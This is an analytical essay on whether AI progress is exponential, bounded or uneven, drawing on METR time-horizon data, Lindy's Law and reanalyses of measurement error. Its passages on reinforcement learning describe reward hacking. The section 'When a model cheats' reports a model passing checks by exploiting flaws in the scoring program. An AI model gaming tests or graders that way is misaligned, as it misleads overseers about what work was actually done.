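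The evidence was less clear in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Cotra's interval for its time horizon starts at 5.3 hours, just below the single curve's unadjusted ceiling. Later models, together with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, made the evidence clearer.

Measurement error does not seem large enough to explain why Astra's horizon exceeds the predicted plateau. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's human completion times. METR treats its average for each task as exact, but this analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose times were guesses. The guesses matter most for long tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. In this analysis, a systematic error as large as the differences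 between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Astra's horizon were too high by that much, the true value would be about 17 hours, still twice the adjusted ceiling of the single curve and a little above the limit for the two-part model.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, much less than the horizons did. This is evidence against a plateau, which would appear as a lengthening doubling time whatever the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those people would have finished sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and hiding some of the recent growth, so this bias would not support a plateau either.

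The plateau that Ge and colleagues described did not occur when expected. However, they had also set out to show that existing exponential forecasts were fragile, and they were right about that. METR's long-run trend badly underestimated how fast horizons would grow in 2026.

### Every exponential ends, but when?

The general argument for a ceiling, which does not depend on any one dataset, is that growth uses up something it depends on. In an epidemic, each infected person infects others, so cases multiply, but the disease can spread only to people who have not yet caught it. If the growth rate is proportional to the share of people still uninfected, the total follows the logistic formula from the first section, with the population as the ceiling. AI development also depends on inputs that cannot grow forever, such as chips, electricity and money.

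The blogger Scott Alexander accepts this but denies that it helps with forecasting. His May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the world airspeed record as an example of a real ceiling. Three or four generations of engine each improved until they reached their limits, and the last reached about 3,500 km/h. No government or company then had enough reason to pay for something better, so the record has stood. Engineers could have worked out the limits of each engine, and economists could have seen that demand was missing. Either would have been a better guide than the shape of the curve.

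The history resembles the model of Ge and colleagues, with one technology after another running out of room. It also shows how long a run of S-curves can keep a trend going. Moore's Law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

Alexander then gives three cases in which forecasters called a slowdown too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that countries' falling birth rates would level off, but the rates mostly kept falling. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. Alexander ranks the third case, the paper by Ge and colleagues, as the worst because the next model released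 after their analysis was far above their curve.

These cases show that a forecaster can be right about a ceiling and wrong about the date by decades, but not how often that happens, because Alexander chose forecasts that had failed. Somebody could compile an equally embarrassing list of trends that people extended too far, including the airspeed record. Alexander also qualifies his birth-rate example, because he thinks South Korea's rate may have stopped falling the year before.

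### How long does a trend last?

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for anyone who distrusts detailed models of AI progress. Under this rule, a process will last about as long again as it already has, if nothing else is known about it. He gives the example of a visitor reading a sign at a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the visitor would have to be extraordinarily lucky to see it erupt within the hour, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

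The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. A process of age t will then survive for at least another s years with probability

P = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The trend therefore had a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, and a 22% chance of ending sooner, which is the figure he reports. The chance of survival falls to one half when the additional time equals the era's current age, so the median forecast is another seven years.

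Alexander says that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median, and the average is infinite because very long survivals are too likely. The formula belongs to the family of Pareto distributions, in which the survival probability is t/(t + s) raised to some power, and he wonders what such a distribution could mean for AI. Squaring the expression makes the average exactly seven years, but it also raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40% and cuts the median to under three years.

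The starting date matters even more. He says the count should start when the trend last changed shape. Progress in AI sped up with the first reasoning models, so an estimate of how long the current pace will last should arguably start from September 2024. The table applies the simple version of his rule to three starting dates.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years | Median date of the change |
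|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2017, by Alexander's dating) | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| Start of the "scaling era" (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| First reasoning model (September 2024) | 1.7 years | 55% | early 2028 |

With the last starting date, Lindy's Law implies that the growth trend is slightly more likely than not to change within two years. Growth could plateau, return to its slower exponential pace from before 2024, or speed up again, and the rule does not give the odds of each.

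Even with an agreed starting date, it is doubtful that we are observing AI progress at a random moment, as the rule assumes. A visitor's arrival at a geyser is unrelated to its last eruption, but people ask how long AI progress will last because it has become spectacular, and an exponential trend is more spectacular late in its life than early. That would make the remaining time shorter than the rule suggests. The rule also allows a very wide range of outcomes. Ten years into Moore's Law, it would have given the trend only a 20% chance of lasting 40 more years, which it did.

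Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only for people in complete ignorance, and he doesn't think forecasters are completely ignorant about AI. He uses it mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that critics who expect AI to level off before some worrying point should either explain their model of what drives progress, including the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms, or say why they reject the law. Ge and colleagues have a model, but its only inputs are dates and test results, so it gives no reason for the ceiling to be where the fit puts it.

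### "Exponential" in public and "logistic" in the footnote

Loose language has made the dispute worse. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes a popular newsletter on AI, used the word "exponential" eight times in a March 2026 post, "The Shape of the Thing". A Substack reply, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, points out that Mollick had put an asterisk on the claim of exponential improvement in an earlier post on X, explaining that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. The newsletter had no such asterisk, and the reply treats the difference as more than a technicality.

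Mollick's evidence included four charts of benchmark scores with exponential curves drawn through them. All four benchmarks have a maximum of 100%, which the curves would soon pass. On GDPval, where experts compare AI work with that of professionals, the fitted score doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores had climbed from about 12% to about 94%, and the curve lay above the scores of all eight of the latest models. The curve for Humanity's Last Exam was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in the middle, as happens when an exponential is fitted to points that lie closer to a straight line. On the fourth benchmark, a collection of logic puzzles, scores stayed under 10% for years, jumped within about a month, and then rose by a smaller amount.

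The reply is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for a percentage. Its conclusion that the charts are evidence of AI progress slowing down doesn't follow, because percentage scores flatten near the top even when models improve steadily. One of the reply's examples is that the latest gain on GDPval, from 71% to 83%, was smaller than any earlier one. Under the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, that 12-point gain takes as much improvement as a rise from 50% to almost 67%. The charts are therefore not evidence for or against a ceiling on capability itself.

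METR's horizon has no built-in maximum, so the reply raises a different objection, that rising horizons might simply mean companies let their models run for longer. This misreads the unit, which is the hours a person would need. But longer runs may still help explain why horizons are rising. On the puzzle benchmark, the leading entry cost $8.08 per attempt, while an earlier model from the same company, run at a lower setting, cost $0.28. If much of the improvement comes from spending more on each attempt, it could slow down when the spending does.

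The reply overstates how much Mollick concedes with his asterisk. Calling a logistic curve "exponential" is misleading only if its ceiling is near, and calling it logistic doesn't establish how high that ceiling is.

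## The case that progress is uneven

On the uneven reading, AI has improved at very different speeds in different kinds of work, so it is a mistake to describe its progress with a single curve, as the exponential and bounded readings do. The usual charts mainly cover work that is easy to score. People who hold this view expect the fastest gains in tasks whose results can be checked, because of how companies train reasoning models.

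The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the most sweeping version of this case. Anyone who claims that AI is improving exponentially or levelling off needs an interval scale of capability, on which each step up is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. The essay argues that no such scale exists, because every available measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself.

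That argument would also rule out calling progress uneven, because "coding has improved faster than judgement" compares two amounts and so needs a common scale too. Human working time is an imperfect common scale, but it allows a rough comparison between, say, programming and office work. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney make a more modest claim that needs no scale. Quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

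### The jagged frontier

This pattern is usually called the "jagged frontier", after *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In that study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and had the others work without it. On 18 tasks of a kind that GPT-4 handled well, such as proposing and marketing a new product, the consultants with access completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

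The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. It required combining figures from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Consultants who used GPT-4 on it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The two kinds of task seemed about equally hard to people. The "frontier" is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is "jagged" because how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

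This finding covered one model at one moment. A jagged frontier could still advance at the same speed everywhere, and one curve would then describe progress quite well. The case that progress is uneven depends on the stronger claim that some parts of the frontier advance much faster than others.

Jaggedness has lasted. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 study, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to Zvi to solve extremely hard problems but have great trouble working out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was already solved (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

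### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Reinforcement learning starts with a problem and a way to score answers to it. The model attempts the problem many times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

A method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 shows the arithmetic. If a share p of the attempts at a problem succeed, and an attempt has a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the attempt's weight in the update is

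A = (r − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, so p is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58, which pushes the model towards whatever the four successful attempts did differently. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs a very large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

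Code and mathematics meet these requirements unusually well. A test suite runs the model's program and checks whether it works, and a proof checker such as Lean automatically verifies proofs written in a formal language. If each test takes ten seconds, a thousand machines can score a million attempts in under three hours. An expert who spent half an hour on each attempt would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

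Some results also arrive slowly, however much a company spends. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Running more projects in parallel gives more results per round, but the next round of training still has to wait for those results.

Training also depends on the quality of the score. If a judge correctly tells good work from bad 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise, good work gets a positive verdict 70% of the time and bad work 30% of the time, so the average gap in reward is 0.4 instead of 1. Training could still work, but it would need roughly six times as many attempts (1/0.4²) to get the same signal. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because with more attempts the model only learns to exploit them. For example, if a judge favours long, confident answers, the model learns to write that way.

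DeepSeek gave this danger, known as reward hacking, as a reason for not using a neural network as the judge when it trained R1's experimental forerunner. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. Companies short of human judges can have another AI grade the work against a list of criteria, but the model then learns to produce what the grader prefers. GPT-6.2 Astra struck Zvi as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user intended. His impression is consistent with training on an AI grader's scores, but it does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

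Code tests can also have flaws that a model learns to exploit. Work is more or less checkable depending on how cheap, quick and accurate the check is.

The record of 2024 and 2025 fits this account. Bengio and colleagues observed in October 2025 that reasoning models achieved their first striking results where answers were easy to verify. They warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. In Epoch AI's comparison, progress sped up on three measures that concentrated on programming and mathematics, but not on one built from unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI notes that companies had deliberately targeted those two fields and that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

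### Levels and speeds across domains

Automatic scoring also determines which tasks end up in a benchmark. Naam points out that success or failure has to be judged mechanically, which favors clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point about METR's tasks, which are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Progress is therefore easiest to measure on the same tasks that are easiest to train models on.

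METR acknowledges part of this problem in its January note on the limits of time horizons. Most human tasks that take months require collaboration, but every task in its suite is self-contained, and none involves a multi-turn conversation with a person. So if a model reached a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Marcus suggests testing whether a model can watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and sensibly discuss its main plot points. A model's success at 16-hour software tasks is little guide to how it would do on that test.

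In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks with known or estimated human completion times. The benchmarks included science questions, competition mathematics, programming, video, robotics, computer use and self-driving cars. Models could handle science, mathematics and programming tasks that take people about an hour or more, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

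The rates of improvement differed much less. METR describes them as generally similar to the seven-month doubling time in its original work, but Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly.

Whether the gap is in level or in speed matters a great deal. If two horizons differ by a factor R and both double every D months, the shorter one lags behind by

lag = D × log₂R

If AI's time horizon is 50 times longer in programming than in computer use, and both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about 23 months behind. What AI does in programming today would then suggest what it will do on a computer screen in about two years. If the computer-use horizon instead doubles every eight months, the ratio between the two also doubles every eight months, so a 50-fold gap becomes 400-fold after two years and the lag keeps growing.

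Computer use has so far behaved more like the first case. OSWorld, a benchmark from April 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. At release, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on a corrected version of the benchmark. AI had matched the human reference score in under two years, in a domain that METR's comparison had shown to be far behind.

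*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the horizon, found the same pattern in its own set of tasks. METR rated each task's "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features it had, such as an environment that changes during the work or mistakes that can't be undone. Models did much worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. However, the range of messiness was narrow, with an average of about 3 features per task and a maximum of 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

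These comparisons are evidence against the idea that AI has advanced only in code and mathematics. They provide little evidence about taste and judgement, because nearly all the tasks had results that a computer could score. A program can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right formula or whether a robot has picked up a block. Measuring progress on tasks without such a check requires paying people to judge the results.

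### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something important, be hard to cheat on, and be practical to run, and no program can check whether a design does all three. METR employees design evaluations for a living, so they were judging work they know well.

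According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can be competent enough to pass but still not worth running for an organisation with better ideas of its own. METR's description is the better guide to progress because it compares models over time, while the employees' verdict better indicates what the designs are worth at present.

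In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There is no answer key for the strength of an argument, so a test like this has to use human ratings as its standard, and a model that noticed a flaw all the raters had missed would lose marks for it.

METR had used a similar test two months earlier, when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One task used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Another was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given standard as fast as possible. Both tasks are relevant to AI research, but the second is scored on speed, and a company could train a model on it directly.

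Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Small samples are part of the difficulty. Suppose 2% of a model's designs are useful and raters have time to read 20. They will find no useful design about two times in three. If a later model raises the rate fivefold, to 10%, they will still find none about one time in eight. On a coding benchmark, a company can run thousands of attempts and detect far smaller improvements. Even if judgement were improving as fast as coding, the evidence for it would arrive later and look weaker.

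The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The results support the claim that models' judgement lags behind their coding. They are weaker support for the claim that judgement is improving more slowly, because moving from clearly below a standard to borderline above it within a year is real progress, and nobody knows how to convert that progress into doublings.

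### An uneven profile, and no learning on the job

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten broad abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of human mental abilities. Each ability was worth ten points, and a score of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
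| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the gains were uneven, and three of the ten rows did not change. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 extra points, as expected from the training mechanism. Vision and hearing account for another ten, and companies achieved much of that by building models that accept images and sound as well as text. How easily answers can be checked is therefore not the only reason some abilities improve faster. GPT-5 already has the maximum score in mathematics, so the profile cannot show any later improvement there.

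The clearest gap is long-term memory, where the score was zero. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the company normally leaves them fixed while people use the model. The model can also use the text in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It keeps none of that text after a session ends unless the surrounding software has saved notes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares using AI to working with a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

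Time horizons are poorly suited to detecting this gap. METR's human times come from people who, like the model, are new to the task. A person who stays in a job for a year learns which colleagues to ask, which parts of the code break and what the manager cares about. A model's horizon could double repeatedly without the model learning any of this, because each test starts from scratch.

Agents can partly make up for weak long-term memory by writing notes and reading them back, and longer context windows let them take in more of a project's history. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. They work best for facts that can be written down. Companies also replace their models every few months, but a new general model does not learn the habits of a particular office.

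### Do the low points matter?

People who think AI progress follows a single curve reply that AI also improves at the tasks it does badly. Image and speech recognition were once among those tasks, and Karnofsky concludes from such reversals that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. OSWorld and METR's evaluation-design task are newer examples. A list of what AI cannot do today is therefore a weak guide to what it will be unable to do in two years.

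This is a good reply to anyone who treats a particular weakness as permanent, but it doesn't show that all weaknesses disappear at the same pace. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score for storing memories stayed at zero while the score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10. If Zvi is right about GPT-6.2 Astra, a model can also get worse at understanding its users while it gets better at hard problems.

The tasks that AI still does badly can also matter more than its average performance. If AI does 80% of the work on a project a hundred times faster and people do the other 20% at their old pace, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 4.8. Making the AI ten times faster again raises that figure only to just under 5, so further progress on such a project depends mostly on the part that AI cannot yet do.

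Another reply is that people's abilities are uneven too, and that doesn't make human intelligence an illusion. Psychologists find that one general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores across a range of mental tests. The single number behind the Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for about 81% of the variation among AI models, which makes AI look less uneven than people.

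The comparison is misleading because the AI figure pools models released over several years, and newer models are better at most things. Pooling the test scores of children aged 5 to 18 would also produce a very strong general factor, since older children do better at nearly everything. A high figure shows that abilities have tended to rise together over time, but not that they are in balance at any given moment.

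Uneven ability is also easier to predict in people than in AI models. An employer who hires a good mathematician can assume she will understand an instruction and remember it next week. The consultants in the 2023 experiment made mistakes because they had no comparable way to tell which problems GPT-4 would get wrong.

### Evidence of carry-over

The most important reply is that skill on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that are harder to check. A model that learns to find mistakes in its own proofs might also find them in its own legal arguments. If so, companies could improve their models at everything by training them on code and mathematics, and the shortage of good judges for hard-to-check work would matter much less.

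In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas. They compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had not improved as much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability. The other domains included science questions, coding and planning, where answers are also fairly easy to check, so the experiment is better evidence that gains carry over between checkable fields than that they carry over from mathematics to tasks that require judgement.

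Anthropic makes a more striking claim, quoted by Zvi, that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic says that on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the model outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. This would be a large transfer of ability from text and code, for which the model is mainly known, to physical movement. But the model may have been trained on other robotics tasks, and only Anthropic knows what the training included. It is also easy to check whether a robot has completed a task such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

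METR's evaluation-design task comes closest to the disputed case, since it has no automatic test for success and models still improved on it within a year. Skills learned on checkable tasks may have carried over, or companies may have hired experts to grade similar work and trained models on the grades. An experiment could separate these explanations by training one of two identical models only on checkable tasks, then asking judges to compare both models' work on tasks without an automatic test, without telling them which model produced which.

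## Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Suppose x is the horizon that AI would reach at some date if nothing limited its growth. A logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of L then gives

y = x/(1 + x/L)

The exponential is higher than the logistic curve by a factor of 1 + x/L, where x is the exponential's value and L is the logistic curve's ceiling. The two differ by 1% when x is a hundredth of the ceiling, and by 10% when it is a tenth. Errors in measured horizons are far larger than these differences.

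### How near the ceiling has to be

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Each end is a factor of about 2.5 from the middle on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that the model's horizon would have been 20 hours without any ceiling, and that the horizon doubles every four months while it is far below a ceiling. The last column shows how long the exponential takes to reach 2.5 times the height of the logistic curve.

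| Ceiling | Horizon at Mythos Preview | One year later | Months until the gap reaches 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 hours | 160 hours | – |
| 1,000 hours | 19.6 hours | 138 hours | 25 |
| 100 hours | 16.7 hours | 62 hours | 12 |
| 40 hours | 13.3 hours | 32 hours | 6 |
| 20 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours | 2 |

Every figure in the second column lies inside METR's interval. The measurement could rule out a ceiling below about 15 hours, but not one as low as 20 hours.

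With errors of this size, the gap between the curves becomes visible only when the horizon reaches 60% of its ceiling, which is past the inflection point. Cutting the error to a factor of 1.5 would make it visible at a third of the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours, about six months after the Mythos evaluation, narrows the range of possible ceilings a little. By then the curve with a 20-hour ceiling would have reached 15 hours, and the one with a 40-hour ceiling 23 hours. If Astra's figure is also uncertain by a factor of 2.5, its true horizon could be anything from 16 to 100 hours, which just excludes the curve with the 20-hour ceiling but not the one with the 40-hour ceiling.

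The example understates the difficulty, because it treats the early growth rate as known. In practice, analysts must estimate that rate from the same noisy points, and a slightly slower exponential can look like a curve that has begun to bend. Measuring more models helps, since some errors average out. METR notes in its January discussion of limitations that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual values, because the models' results are correlated. But if METR has misjudged the length of its hardest tasks, all the leading models' horizons are wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't remove that error.

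Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion from METR's individual task results in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), two curves that can bend upwards, and one that saturates. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The average date for reaching a 125-year horizon was July 2032 with the straight line and December 2029 with the quadratic curve, one of the two that can bend upwards. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly differed from what he had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it.

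A commenter from METR replied that some of the curves would fit poorly if results going back to 2019 were included. Moss refitted the curves to the longer record and found little change, apart from a visible kink around the time growth sped up. According to METR's January note, there is also little data for estimating how quickly doublings get easier in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and changing that setting can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

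### What a minute of human time is worth

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

with

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the human time, and f is a flexible curve that may rise steeply in some places and slowly in others but can never fall. All the models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

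The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. Their method did better than the best version of METR's on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same answer.

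METR's chart shows time horizons doubling three and a half times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and o1, at about 40 minutes. Just over three of those doublings fall in the flat stretch below 30 minutes, but none of the nearly six from o1 to Astra do. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on what the horizons of models from 2023 and 2024 mean in minutes, but not on the rise since o1.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself, α, and rescaled it, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to have been measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. If so, the slope of METR's chart before o1 can be read as a trend in ability, even where its labels in minutes are unreliable. This is evidence against the idea that progress before o1 was slower than the chart suggests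 and the later speed-up larger. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

They do warn that the relationship may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours the tasks covered. Cotra's argument that long projects are bundles of shorter jobs implies another flat stretch, somewhere in the range of weeks. If there is one, horizons would rise sharply when models reached it, without any jump in ability. Readers of the November results need to know the shape of f for the new, longer tasks before they treat a steeper trend as faster progress.

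### How METR's choices move the latest values

METR gives the most detailed account of the errors in its own measurements. In its March note on modelling assumptions, it names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours, so a few tasks can change a leading model's result substantially. Leaving out METR's published tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public AI-research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

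Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be the ones whose times METR has overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR's analysis in the note involved adding extra noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed.

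An error that affects only the newest models distorts the growth rate. After GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months using the published value for Opus 4.6, but every 5.5 months using the lower value, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could come from noise in the task lengths. METR's January note reports a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that a consistent error in the guessed times of long tasks could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

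Measurement error affects the long trend much less than the short one. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks threefold, and this affects only the latest model, correcting the error would remove 1.6 doublings. Over one year at a four-month pace, that would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to 8.5. Over the nine doublings between GPT-4 and Astra, the doubling time would rise only from about 4.5 months to 5.4.

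The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the success curve. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but strong models sometimes do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

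*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems. It calls the logistic curve a convenience rather than a description of how a model's reasoning fails. An alternative curve, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This is more reassuring for rankings than for growth rates over a few months, where a factor of 1.5 makes a large difference.

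METR corrected a mistake of the same kind in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the trend over time came out too steep. But the correction changed the horizons by at most 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace.

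### When a model cheats

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating made a larger difference than any of these corrections. A model cheats when it passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR published a horizon for Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A third way of scoring these attempts gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

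The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. The lowest is slightly below the horizon of Opus 4.6 from February, so someone plotting it would see growth levelling off. The middle value is almost twice what METR's fastest trend, a doubling every 89 days, would have predicted ten months after GPT-5. The highest would look like explosive growth.

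No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated is obviously right. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have completed the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits a model with work it did not do. Excluding them makes models look better than they are if they cheat most often on tasks that are too hard for them. Running the tasks again with the loophole closed would be better, although a capable model may find another one.

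The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November fixes the shortage of long tasks, which was the main reason that results above 16 hours were unreliable. It does little to improve the human times, since those for the added tasks are also estimates, according to Newsroom America. METR had already fixed the March mistake. How to score cheating remains unsettled, and if anything it matters more on tasks that models cannot yet do honestly.

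### The scale of the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use the time people take to complete tasks. A point on the index represents a change in the odds of success, and the size of that change depends on the benchmark. Five points multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on the imaginary benchmark in the first section, but by only about 1.6 on a benchmark that separates models half as sharply.

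A "linear" or "accelerating" trend in the index is partly a result of its S-shaped formula. Equal steps on the index represent equal improvements only if that formula holds for every benchmark and at every level of ability. If real scores approach their maximum more slowly than the formula assumes, for example because some questions are faulty, the index will underestimate the best models until harder tests replace the old ones. The line would flatten and then recover even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

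The index links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but once an old test saturates, it contributes almost nothing to the scores of later models. Suppose a coding test replaces a saturated science quiz, and models then improve twice as fast at coding as at science. The index will follow the coding gains because it no longer measures progress in science. This probably biases the index towards fast growth, since companies train hardest on what the current benchmarks test.

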